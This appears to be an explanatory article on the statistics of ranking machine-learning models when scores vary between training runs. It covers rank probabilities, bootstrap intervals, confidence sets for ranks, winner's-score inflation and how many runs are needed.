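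An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained copies of a model, and it often makes fewer errors than those copies do on average. A model may therefore rank higher by its ensemble's score than by its average score, so *Representable but Unlearned* reports the two separately. A matrix computed from the scores of single runs does not apply to ensembles.

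## How do you estimate rank probabilities from few runs, or from one?

Enumerating combinations of runs gives exact rank probabilities only for the runs already trained. Suppose a researcher trains A and B three times each, and every run of A scores higher than every run of B. A ranks first in all nine pairings, so the rank probability matrix gives it a 100% chance of first place. But two identical models would produce this result one time in 20, by the same count as in the permutation test. With five runs each, the chance is 1 in 252.

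A modest real difference often produces the same result. If the gap is σ and the scores are normal, B wins 24% of single-run comparisons, yet all three runs of A beat all three runs of B in about 26% of experiments. In those experiments, the enumeration gives B a 0% chance of winning a single-run comparison instead of the correct 24%.

The enumeration isn't biased, because its errors average out over many such experiments, but any single experiment can be far off. For two identical models with n runs each, A's estimated chance of beating B has a standard error of

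√((2n + 1)/(12n²)),

which is the known result for the Mann–Whitney statistic, a count of the same pairings. The true chance is 50%, and the standard error is 25 percentage points with three runs each, 19 with five and 13 with ten. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 67 runs of each model.

### Resampling the runs

The *bootstrap* is the usual way to put an error bar on such an estimate. It randomly draws n runs from each model's n runs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the estimate. After thousands of repetitions, the error bar is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

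The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in A's chance of winning when all of A's runs beat all of B's. The same is true in every resample, so the interval has zero width, at 100%.

The range is also too narrow in less extreme cases, such as a 95% interval for one model's mean score over three runs. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs from three with replacement. One of them picks the lowest run every time, and another picks the highest every time. Each accounts for 3.7% of draws, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are distributed symmetrically, all three runs land above the true mean one time in eight, and all three land below it one time in eight, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

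Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured this problem on real training runs. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and its scores vary a lot between runs. They trained several methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, and one method, DER, 200 times. They then drew small samples of DER's runs and checked how often the bootstrap interval from a sample contained the average of all 200. They concluded that the interval for the mean score on a single game needs at least 20–30 runs to come close to its nominal 95% coverage, and for many games it still fell short with 30. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs.

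The bootstrap did much better for scores that summarise all 26 games. This *stratified* bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each game and then computes the summary. Five to ten runs per game were enough, but three were too few. The improvement makes sense because 26 games with three runs each provide 78 scores, and the errors in the estimated spreads partly cancel.

Drawing n runs with replacement from n gives averages whose standard deviation is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) in every game, so this error does not cancel when scores are averaged over the games. If that overall average is roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval should contain the true value about 89% of the time with three runs, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Widening the interval by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)) corrects for this.

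Agarwal and colleagues also used the stratified bootstrap to plot rank probabilities for nine methods of controlling simulated robots. Most methods did not consistently rank above those their own papers had claimed to improve on. The plots show the ranks of averages over several runs, so they vary less than a matrix for single runs would.

The number of runs can change which model has the better summary score on average. Papers on the Atari benchmark often rank methods by the median of the 26 game averages, and this median is biased when each average comes from only a few runs. For one method, going from 5 to 100 runs changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its lead over a competitor. The size and direction of the bias differ between methods, so resampling the same few runs more times can't remove it.

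### Using other models to estimate σ

With three runs, the least certain quantity is σ, the run-to-run standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. When several models have similar run-to-run standard deviations, a researcher can *pool* them by averaging the models' estimated variances and taking the square root. Ten models with three runs each provide 20 independent pieces of information about σ instead of two, which narrows the interval to between 0.77 and 1.44 times the estimate.

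A model of how scores vary also allows results that have not happened yet. Suppose A scores 90.8, 90.6 and 90.5, and B scores 90.4, 90.3 and 90.1. The averages differ by 0.37 points and the pooled σ is 0.15. The chance that B wins the next single-run comparison depends on how many sources of uncertainty the calculation includes:

| What the calculation includes | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|
| Only the nine pairings of existing runs | 0% |
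| Normal variation around the two averages | 4.5% |
| Also the error in the averages | 7% |
| Also the error in σ | 11% |

The second row uses the misordering formula with estimates in place of the true values. The third row adds the variance of each average of n runs, σ²/n, which raises the standard deviation of the predicted difference from σ√2 to σ√(2(1 + 1/n)). The last row replaces the normal curve with Student's t distribution, whose heavier tails account for estimating σ from only six scores. If eight other models with three runs each had shown the same spread, the better estimate of σ would lower the 11% to about 8%.

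Pooling is misleading when one model is much less stable than the others. A model that occasionally fails in training raises the pooled σ, which then overstates the variation between runs of the stable models and understates that of the unstable one.

*Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise called *partial pooling*. Its statistical model gives each method its own mean and σ, but assumes that the means come from one common distribution and the σs from another. The fewer or more erratic a method's runs are, the more the model pulls its estimates towards typical values. The model also includes a term for the luck that all methods share when they train on the same sample of data.

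The fitted model gives both the probability that one method's *mean* is better and the spread of the difference in a new experiment, which are easy to confuse. The comparison covered methods that attach uncertainty estimates to their predictions, each trained 50 times on different random samples. With 50 training examples per sample, Monte Carlo dropout had an average error score of 0.192 (standard deviation 0.015), and deep ensembles had 0.206 (standard deviation 0.017). The probability that dropout had the better mean was 1.000 to three decimals. But given these means and standard deviations, if a researcher trained each method once, on separate samples, the ensemble would come out ahead about 27% of the time. More runs push the first probability towards 0 or 1, but the 27% would stay about the same because it describes single runs.

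Bayesian models need starting assumptions (*priors*) about the means and spreads. With 50 runs per method, the priors have little effect, but with three runs, the choice of prior for σ can noticeably change the answer. The answer also depends on which runs are included. Zhan and colleagues left out one method's failed runs, so the results for that method show how well it does when training succeeds, rather than what a researcher who trains it once should expect.

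### Confidence sets for ranks

A *confidence set* estimates where a model would rank if we knew every model's true mean. It is a range of ranks built to contain the model's true rank in at least 95% of experiments. It doesn't give the probability of each rank in the next round of training.

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, give a method that works for any quantities with estimates and standard errors. Their example ranks five areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do as adults:

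| Area | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence set for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

For Trenton, the calculation goes like this:

1. Compute the difference between Trenton and each of the other four areas.
2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all four intervals are right at once in 95% of experiments.
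3. Count the areas that are clearly better. Only Linton is, so Trenton can't be higher than second.
4. Count the areas that are clearly worse. Only Albany is, so Trenton can't be lower than fourth.

For the sets to be right for all five areas at once, the second step has to cover every pair, which makes the intervals wider. A variant with one-sided intervals lists the areas that could be among the top k. Only Linton could be first, and four areas could be in the top two.

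*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides the method as an R package. For training runs, each estimate is a model's average score, and its standard error is σ/√n. The package's results are reliable only if the averages are close to normally distributed and the standard errors are accurate, which the theory guarantees only for large samples. With three runs of each of two equally good models, you would wrongly find a difference 12% of the time instead of 5% if you treated the estimated standard errors as exact, even if scores are perfectly normal. When there are few runs and the models have similar σs, Tukey's older method for comparing all pairs is safer because it accounts for the error in estimating a pooled σ.

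In the example from the previous section, where A, B and C had four runs each and averages of 90.70, 90.65 and 90.25, Tukey's method requires a difference of about 1.2 points to rank one model above another. No pair is that far apart, so the confidence set for every model is first to third. The matrix for the same runs gave B a 52% chance of first place and C 14%. These results are compatible because the matrix probabilities assume that the twelve scores are representative of the models, whereas the confidence sets account for the uncertainty in so few scores, which is too large to establish any part of the order.

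Mogstad and colleagues prove that bootstrapping the ranks and reporting the middle 95% fails when there are more than two contenders and some are nearly tied. Suppose 100 models have almost identical true means, and one is first by a tiny margin. Its observed average could rank anywhere. If it ranks in the middle, resampling moves it between roughly 10th and 90th place, so the interval misses first place. With exact ties, the chance that the interval contains the true rank falls towards zero as the number of models grows.

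Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, point out that Bayesian intervals for ranks can also miss the true rank too often, because ranks are whole numbers and the usual large-sample theory doesn't apply to them. Their alternative simulates the noise many times and keeps the rankings that could plausibly have produced the data. Its guarantee holds for small samples, but only if the noise can be simulated from a known distribution. Three runs are too few to learn much about that distribution, so for trained models the guarantee also depends on an assumption about the noise.

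### One run per model: a simulated competition

Most leaderboards have one run per entry, which gives no information about σ at all. Bosma and colleagues nevertheless estimated how often the winner of a medical-imaging competition would win again if every team retrained its system. The competition, PI-CAI, was for detecting prostate cancer in MRI scans. They had retrained a system for the same task seven times, on similar data, and its competition score had varied with a standard deviation of 0.013. Their simulation works as follows:

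1. Centre a normal distribution on each entry's published score, and give every entry σ = 0.013.
2. Draw one new score for each entry and note which is highest.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times and count the wins.

The published scores were 0.757, 0.752, 0.752, 0.742 and 0.740. Bosma and colleagues report that the winner wins again only 38% of the time. Integrating the same formula numerically gives 39.5%, and the difference may come from rounding in the published inputs. Recording every place in the same draws, instead of only the first, would give the whole rank probability matrix.

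### The published score is a noisy draw too

The simulation treats each published score as the entry's true mean. But that score came from a single run, which was as subject to luck as the new run will be, so the simulation accounts for only part of the luck involved.

Suppose that before seeing the scores we consider every possible mean equally likely (a *flat prior*). After seeing a score x, our estimate of the mean is then a normal distribution centred on x with standard deviation σ. The next run differs from that mean by another independent draw with standard deviation σ. The variances add up to 2σ², so the next score has a standard deviation of σ√2 around x, or 0.018 here. The correction takes one extra line in the program:

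```
repeat 100,000 times:
    for each entry:
        mean = published score - σ * (random normal number)
        new score = mean + σ * (another random normal number)
    rank the new scores
```

Numerical integration gives these chances of first place:

| Published score | Luck in the new run only | Luck in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.757 | 39.5% | 33.9% |
| 0.752 | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| 0.752 | 23.9% | 23.6% |
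| 0.742 | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| 0.740 | 5.5% | 8.6% |

The flat prior is still too generous to the winner. It allows each entry's mean to be anything, regardless of how the others did, whereas systems for the same task usually perform similarly. An entry that comes first among similar ones has probably had good luck, and one that comes last has probably had bad luck. To allow for this, we can assume, as in the leaderboard formula, that the true means are normally distributed with standard deviation τ. The best estimate of each mean then lies closer to the average of all entries, at a fraction

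w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

of the published distance from that average. The next score has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + w) around this estimate.

If τ equals σ, then w is ½, so the gaps between the entries halve and the winner's chance of winning again falls to 28%. The scores suggest that τ may be even smaller. Real differences and luck together should give the published scores a variance of about τ² + σ², so their standard deviation should be at least 0.013, but it is 0.0073. Taken literally, this would mean the entries don't really differ, and each would have a 20% chance of winning.

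Five scores are too few to settle this. If all five entries were equally good and σ were 0.013, scores this close together would occur about 13% of the time, so the result isn't very surprising. The competing systems may also have been more stable than the one Bosma and colleagues retrained. If these five were the best of a larger field, selection would also have brought their scores closer together. If σ is right, the winner's chance is therefore probably between 20% and 34%, and the flat-prior figure is best read as an upper estimate.

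### How far can you trust a borrowed σ?

The value 0.013 comes from seven runs, so if scores are normal, its 95% interval goes from about 0.008 to 0.029. As the value rises across that range, the winner's chance under the flat prior falls from 41% to 26%. This uncertainty is larger than the correction from σ to σ√2.

Borrowing σ from a different task is much riskier. Among the systems that Bosma and colleagues retrained, the standard deviation was 0.027 for one measure of finding prostate tumours and only 0.001 for outlining the pancreas. If the competition's σ had been 0.001, its winner would have won again about 99% of the time. They also applied 0.013 to a glaucoma-detection competition and got 45%. That competition involved a different disease and metric, so the 45% shows what would happen if its σ were 0.013 and is hardly an estimate for the real competition.

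If nobody has retrained a similar system, you can still estimate σ. For well-trained two-class classifiers, Jordan's formula gives it from the error rate. Heineman and colleagues also found that noise between the last checkpoints of one run tracks noise between seeds, so you can use the first to estimate the second. Both methods are approximate and would miss an occasional failed run.

The simulation also gives every entry the same σ. Suppose five entries have equal means, but one has twice the σ of the others. That entry comes first in 31% of rounds and last in another 31%, but a simulation with equal σs would put both probabilities at 20%. An unstable entry is therefore more likely to be the current leader, and when it is, its published score deserves more scepticism than the others.

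Coakley and Gundersen have the best evidence on how much σ varies between architectures. They ran 186 experiments of 100 training runs each. In time-series forecasting, the smaller of two models trained on the same data had the lower standard deviation in 111 of 138 pairs. Autoformer, the largest model, had the widest spread on nearly every dataset. The pattern probably has more to do with particular architectures than with size, because it nearly disappeared between the two medium-sized models. In image classification, neither size nor average accuracy reliably predicted the spread. So σ should come from the same architecture where possible, and a similar score is not enough to justify borrowing another model's σ.

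Of their 122 score distributions, 71 failed a normality test, but nearly all of the large departures from normality came from forecasting. For image classifiers, an incorrect σ is therefore likely to cause more trouble than assuming that scores are normal.

If a similar model has many runs, the simulation can use the variation among those runs instead of a normal curve. You first compute each run's *deviation*, which is its score minus the model's average. Then, for each entry in the competition, you pick two deviations at random, subtract the first from the published score and add the second. The subtraction removes a possible amount of luck from the published score, and the addition simulates the luck of a new run. Rare failures then occur about as often as they did in the similar model, provided it had enough runs to show them.

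### What resampling test items computes

Many leaderboards already include rank intervals or probabilities, most of which are computed by resampling the test items. This requires no retraining because it reuses each trained model's existing answers.

Xu and colleagues computed their rank probability matrix by redrawing tasks, as part of a report of this kind called RULER. The report also gives each model a rank interval and uses tiers to group models that cannot be separated. For the software-engineering test SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues used a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard.

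The two tied leaders kept first place in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and both had 80% rank intervals from first to sixth place. With 80% intervals, RULER put 13 of the 173 entries in the leading tier. With 99% intervals, the tier grows to 29 entries. Several entries also shared the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined.

Like the estimate with τ, RULER corrects for the winner's luck, but only for luck with the tasks. It lowers the leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

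Such figures apply to fixed trained copies and don't measure how retraining would change the ranking. For example, the two leaders are both programs built around Claude 4.5 Opus, while the third-placed entry uses a different language model. If Anthropic retrained Claude 4.5 Opus with a new seed, both leaders' scores would probably rise or fall together. Their order might barely change, but both could fall below the third-placed entry or move far ahead of it. Resampling tasks can't reveal this, because every redraw uses answers from the same trained copy.

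A rank interval covers only the variation in the units that the calculation treats as random. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, demonstrate this with 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Each model answered 100 questions per subject, each asked with 100 different wordings of the prompt. When they treated each model's 570,000 answers as separate units, the intervals clearly separated all the models. When they treated the 57 subjects as the units, the average scores stayed the same but the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. For claims about retraining, the unit has to be the run, so five runs each tested on 10,000 items count as five units, not 50,000.

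*Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) trained each of its models once, with seed 42, and warns that a model retrained with another seed could score outside the published intervals. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents in beach videos, resampled its 71 test videos to compute intervals and also retrained two models with three seeds each. The scores from the three seeds fell inside those intervals.

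This is weak reassurance, because three draws from a normal distribution have an average range of 1.7σ, whereas a 95% interval is 3.9 standard errors wide. Even if retraining caused twice the standard deviation that the choice of videos does, the range over three seeds would on average be narrower than the interval. Comparing the standard deviations directly is better. *RipBench* concludes that either source of noise could explain differences of a few points between models.

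The variance of a new run's accuracy on N new test items is σ_real² + p(1 − p)/N, where σ_real is the variation between runs that would remain on an unlimited test. Using the full σ² instead of σ_real² counts some of the variation twice, because part of σ comes from copies getting different items right, and the test-set variance of a single copy already includes that part. For Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifier, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.23 points, almost all of it from the choice of items, while using the full σ² would give 0.27. For the unstable BERT-large, whose σ_real was 2.08 points, retraining would still add much uncertainty.

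## When does choosing on one run risk picking the weaker model?

With one run per model, the risk of picking the weaker of two models is above 5% whenever the gap between them is smaller than 2.3σ. How much the mistake matters depends on whether the trained copy itself will be used. A company about to deploy a trained copy needs to know how good that copy is. A researcher choosing a method to retrain, scale up or publish will probably never use that copy again, so they need to know how the model scores across runs.

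### Choosing a trained copy or choosing a model

In the earlier example with means of 90.5% and 90.0% and σ = 0.5 points, B, the weaker model, scores higher in 24% of rounds. If the copies differ in quality as much as their scores do, B's copy is the better one in those rounds, and a company is right to deploy it. Always deploying the higher-scoring copy then gives an average accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 90.5% for always deploying A's. But if the scores vary only through luck with the test items, every copy of B has a true accuracy of 90.0%, and deploying the higher scorer gives 90.4% on average, slightly less than always deploying A's.

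The image generator in the FID Lottery is close to the first case, and Jordan's fully trained image classifiers are close to the second. A researcher who picks B and then retrains it loses half a point on average, whatever the source of the luck.

Bethard also sorts the uses of random seeds by purpose. Three are safe: keeping the copy that does best on validation data, combining copies from several seeds into an ensemble, and measuring how sensitive a model is to its seed. Two are risky: using a single fixed seed, and comparing architectures by their scores over several seeds when nothing else varies. Bethard read 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 and found a risky use in 48 of them, 24 of each kind.

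Bethard argues for tuning the seed because leaving it untuned underestimates what an architecture can achieve, and cites Dodge and colleagues, who tuned seeds to get simple language models that beat the published results of more complex ones. For a leaderboard of the best possible copies, Bethard would tune every architecture's seed and then compare the chosen copies by resampling the test items.

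However, a good learning rate usually stays good after a small change to the network, and a good seed does not, as Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes suggest. Tuning the seed therefore selects a copy, and what it gains depends on how much of the variation is real. Suppose a developer trains k copies and keeps the one with the best validation score. If scores are normal and the validation set is as large as the test set, the chosen copy's real advantage over an average copy is about

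e_k × σ_real²/σ,

where e_k is the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten draws). The best validation score is e_kσ above the mean, and only a share σ_real²/σ² of that lead is real. With Jordan's figures, the best of ten fully trained CIFAR-10 classifiers gains about 0.01 points. The best of ten fine-tuned copies of BERT-large would gain about 3 points, though probably less in practice, because failed runs make those scores far from normal. Dodge and colleagues were fine-tuning networks of this unstable type, so their success doesn't show that tuning the seed helps in general.

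### What does a wrong choice cost?

A researcher who picks the weaker of two models loses d, the gap between their means. A researcher who picks the better one loses nothing. The average loss from choosing on one run is therefore the gap multiplied by the misordering probability:

d × Φ(−d/(σ√2)).

| Gap d, in units of σ | Chance of picking the weaker model | Average loss, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
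| 0.1 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.05 |

The average loss from choosing on one run of each model is highest when the gap is about 1.06σ, where it reaches 0.24σ. It is lower for tiny gaps because the choice hardly matters, even though it is close to a coin flip, and lower for large gaps because mistakes, though large, almost never happen. A high chance of picking the weaker model is therefore not a reason by itself to do more runs. For two models with the same σ as Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifier, 0.149 points, the average loss is at most 0.04 points.

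Choosing among many models costs more. If the true means of m models are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the winner of a single round is on average

e_m × τ × (1 − τ/√(τ² + σ²))

below the best model. With τ = σ, this is 0.17σ for two models and 0.45σ for ten.

These formulas assume normally distributed scores. In the earlier example, one model usually scores 90% but sometimes 85%, and the other always scores 89.5%. The misordering probability was 80% and the means differ by 0.5 points, so choosing on one run loses 0.4 points on average. The normal formula would give about half that loss for the same means and standard deviations.

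### Why is the winner's score too high?

When several models compete, the winner is usually one that had a good run. If m models are equally good, the highest score is on average e_mσ above their common mean:

| Number of equally good models | Average inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

If ten models each have a true accuracy of 90% and σ = 0.5, the best score on the leaderboard would be about 90.8%. A better new model would then be unlikely to set a record on a single run. If its mean were one σ higher, it would beat any particular one of the ten in 76% of single-run comparisons, but it would beat the best of their ten scores only about 32% of the time.

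The inflation is smaller if the models really differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real. It averages e_mσ²/√(τ² + σ²), or 1.09σ for ten models with τ = σ.

The remedy is to train the winner again and report only the new runs. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to a search in which a program proposes one algorithm after another. Each round tests the current best algorithm and the new candidate on the same freshly drawn simulations, so a lucky score from an earlier round never carries over. The candidate takes over if its average lead exceeds one standard error. An equally good candidate would pass that test about 16% of the time, but such a swap does no harm. These simulations test finished algorithms, so for trained models the fresh draws would have to be new training runs. A correction like RULER's is not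 enough because it only allows for luck with the test items.

Taking the best of several attempts by a single contestant inflates its score in the same way. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks 18 AI models by how well they do research on their own. It draws on 153 sessions, in each of which an AI model tries to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Each AI model's rank depends on its best validated result. If two equally capable AI models had ten and five sessions, the one with ten would lead by about 0.38 standard deviations on average. The page also compares the AI models at equal budgets of time or computing, but it still uses the best session of each.

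### How many runs are enough?

If a researcher averages n runs of each model, σ/√n replaces σ in the misordering formula, so the weaker model comes out ahead with probability Φ(−d√n/(σ√2)). This is at most α when d√n/(σ√2) is at least z, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 for 5%). Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2(zσ/d)².

| Gap d | Runs per model, 10% risk | 5% risk | 1% risk |
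|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| σ | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| σ/2 | 14 | 22 | 44 |
| σ/4 | 53 | 87 | 174 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. If paired runs have a correlation r, that number is multiplied by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 22 runs to 11.

The formula requires d, the gap the researcher is trying to measure. The researcher can set d to the smallest gap that would matter in practice, or limit the average loss instead. With n runs per model, the average loss is at most 0.24σ/√n, whatever the gap. If σ is 0.5 points and the researcher accepts an average loss of 0.05 points, six runs of each model are enough.

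A few runs can mislead even if nobody chose the seeds for their results. *Two Routes to the Middle* (2026), which tests ways to decide which layers of a network should specialise, fixed its seed numbers in advance. In one setting, seeds 0, 1 and 2 averaged 69.60% accuracy, against 68.88% over all 16 seeds. That difference of 0.72 points is larger than the 0.42-point margin the study had set for one of its main comparisons. The average for seeds 0, 1 and 2 equals that of the best three of the 16 seeds. Three seeds picked at random would be the best three only once in 560 times, although a study with many settings has many chances for such a coincidence.

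A statistically significant result may not repeat either. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, derived formulas for the chance that a significant difference between two classifiers will be significant again, and found that p-values just below 0.05 give little assurance of this. For example, suppose the measured gap is normally distributed and every true gap was equally plausible beforehand. If an experiment gives p = 0.05 exactly, an identical experiment has only a 50% chance of reaching significance in the same direction, but about a 92% chance of putting the two averages in the same order.

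### Do the runs vary everything that matters?

Bethard also objects to comparing architectures over seeds. A comparison meant to test whether one architecture is better than another in general should also vary the hyperparameters, because runs that differ only in their seed are a small, biased sample.

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much different sources of randomness change results on five tasks, including image classification, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to immune molecules. They varied one source at a time, with 200 training runs for each, and separately repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each search method. Drawing a new sample of the data for training and testing caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and repeating the hyperparameter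 search caused about as much as changing the initial weights.

Anything that stays fixed across a researcher's runs gives them shared luck, which averaging can't remove. If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs that share the fixed choices, the variance of the average of k runs is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

The first term shrinks with more runs, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.1, ten runs are equivalent to about five independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to about nine, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than ten independent ones.

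In the experiments, a hundred runs that varied only the initial weights gave at most about as much information as two runs that varied everything. When everything except the hyperparameter search varied, a hundred runs gave as much information as between two and a hundred runs that varied everything, depending on the task. Those hundred runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when every run had its own search. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible, even if repeating the search takes too much computing.

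A researcher who will always use the same data and settings doesn't need to vary them. But a claim that a method is better in general covers other data samples and other reasonable settings. If the runs differ only in their seeds, the table of required runs understates how many are needed to support such a claim.

### Adding runs only for the close contenders

Training every model equally often can waste most of the runs on models that are far behind the best. Suppose ten models have σ = 0.5 points. The best has a mean of 90.5%, one rival has 90.25%, and the other eight have 88.5%. Choosing between the top two with a 5% risk of picking the weaker one takes 22 runs each, so giving every model 22 runs would take 220. Training each model three times and then dropping those whose average is more than a point behind the leader's takes fewer runs. This nearly always removes the eight weak models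 and almost never removes the best one. Another 19 runs for each of the remaining two bring the total to 68.

Statisticians call this problem *ranking and selection*, and machine-learning researchers call it *best-arm identification*, after a gambler looking for the best of several slot machines. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) defines a general form of test that allows adaptive plans. At each stage, the tester generates a dataset and a seed, trains both algorithms on them, and can use all earlier results to decide what to do next.

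Looking at the results repeatedly creates a risk of its own. Suppose a researcher tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant result. Two equally good models will then appear to differ about 14% of the time. *AdaStop* (2023), a method for comparing reinforcement-learning agents, controls this error. It works like this:

1. Train every agent N times and add the scores to those from earlier batches.
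2. Compare the largest remaining difference between two agents with a threshold from a permutation test that allows for all the pairs and all the batches.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, declare that pair different, remove it from the list and check the next largest.
4. Stop when no pairs are left or after K batches. The method treats any pairs still on the list as not shown to differ.

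Models with a larger σ should also get more runs. For two models and a fixed total number of runs, the difference between their averages is most precise when each model's number of runs is proportional to its σ. *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (2019) distributed runs unevenly among variants of a scheduling algorithm until every comparison reached a chosen standard error. This usually took only a fraction of the available budget. The full algorithm, which appeared in every comparison, was among those with the most runs.

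A baseline needs extra runs for the same reason. If a researcher compares k variations with one baseline and all have the same σ, the best plan gives the baseline √k times as many runs as each variation. With nine variations and 60 runs in total, giving the baseline 15 runs and each variation five makes the comparisons more precise than giving all ten six runs each.

An unlucky baseline run can make changes look better than they are, as Thomas found in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*. Thomas trained a language model with 163 million parameters and tried eight changes, one run each. Six appeared to reduce the loss (the model's prediction error), by between 0.013 and 0.090. Thomas then retrained the unchanged baseline with two more seeds. The original run had a loss of 3.692, and the new ones had 3.673 and 3.654. The original loss was about 0.019 above the average of the three, so every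 change had looked better by that amount. Compared with the average, two of the six improvements disappear and a third shrinks from 0.023 to 0.004. The largest, from a better learning-rate schedule, is still 0.071.

Thomas argues that most of the noise comes from the initial weights, so changes that kept the same initial weights can be trusted more. The evidence for this is thin. By the usual formula, Thomas's losses have a standard deviation of 0.009 when only the initial weights change and 0.006 when only the later randomness changes. (The post gives higher figures because it omits the division by the number of runs.) With three runs in each group, the standard deviations would differ at least this much about two times in three even if both sources were equally noisy.

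Each run cost more than $50. If a change really reduced the loss by 0.014 and σ were 0.019, getting the order right with 95% confidence would take ten runs each of the baseline and the changed model, or more than $1,000 in total.

### What if retraining is too expensive?

Training a large model even twice can take too much compute. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a method that shows a language model the web address of each document during most of its training. One run of a model with 1.6 billion parameters took 1,536 GPU hours, so they trained each model once. The method raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 55.7 to 56.7.

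To estimate the noise, they took the ordinary model at 90% of its training and finished it three times with different data. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This takes less compute than three full runs, but all three copies share the first 90% of training, including the initial weights. Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances make copies diverge most reliably when the disturbances occur early in training, so 0.1 probably underestimates the noise from complete retraining.

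The one-point gain still looks safe. For single runs to misorder two models one point apart 5% of the time, σ would have to be 0.43, more than four times the estimate. Gao and colleagues also found gains at all four model sizes and on all three training datasets they tried. These make six separate comparisons, and if the method had no effect, the chance that all six would favour it is 1 in 64.

The claim that the method needs 33% less data is less certain. It depends on the new model getting the same score, 56.7, as an ordinary model trained on 50% more data. If σ were 0.2, the true gap between the two models could be about half a point in either direction, which is about half of the one point that the ordinary model gained from the extra data.

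Another option is to measure σ on a smaller version of the model, as Yu and colleagues did for their web-text filters. But σ can change with size. In Jordan's fine-tuning experiments, it was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. If two versions of BERT-large differed by two points, someone who used BERT-base's σ would conclude that one run of each is enough to keep the risk of picking the weaker version to 5%. The risk with one run is actually 26%, and reducing it to 5% takes seven runs of each. The gap can also change with size, and even reverse, as it did between two of the filters that Yu and colleagues compared.

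### What should count as the better model?

The model with the highest mean does not always rank first most often, as the earlier example with A, B and C showed. The mean suits someone who will train the model many times, or for whom every extra point is worth the same. The chance of first place matters to someone who will enter a single run in a competition. A hospital that can train only once may care more about how often a run scores below some minimum.

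The 75% rule that Bouthillier and colleagues proposed in 2021 works like this:

1. Train A and B n times each, and pair each run of A with a run of B, preferably one on the same sample of data.
2. Count the share of pairs in which A scores higher.
3. Resample the pairs many times to get a 95% interval for that share.
4. Conclude that A is better only if the interval's lower end is above 50% and its upper end is above 75%.

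A model that truly wins 65% of pairs can meet the last condition, because the data have to rule out a win rate of 50% but only have to leave 75% possible.

They compared this rule with common practice by simulating pairs of models, with 50 runs each for the rules that use repeated runs. A false positive here means accepting a model that is no better than its rival, and a miss means rejecting one that truly wins at least 75% of pairs:

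| Rule | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, lead above about 2σ | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs each, lead above about 2σ | under 5% | about 90% |
| Beats the rival often enough in 50 pairs | about 5% | about 30% |

The threshold of about 2σ, which matches the typical size of published improvements, explains why averaging did so badly in this comparison. A model that wins 75% of pairs leads by only 0.95σ, so the more precisely a researcher measures its lead, the more likely the measured lead is to fall below 2σ. Without the threshold, averages of 50 runs would rank two such models correctly almost every time. Averaging is therefore a good way to choose between two models, but a rule that also allows a result of "no clear difference" is more useful for deciding whether to publish a claim.

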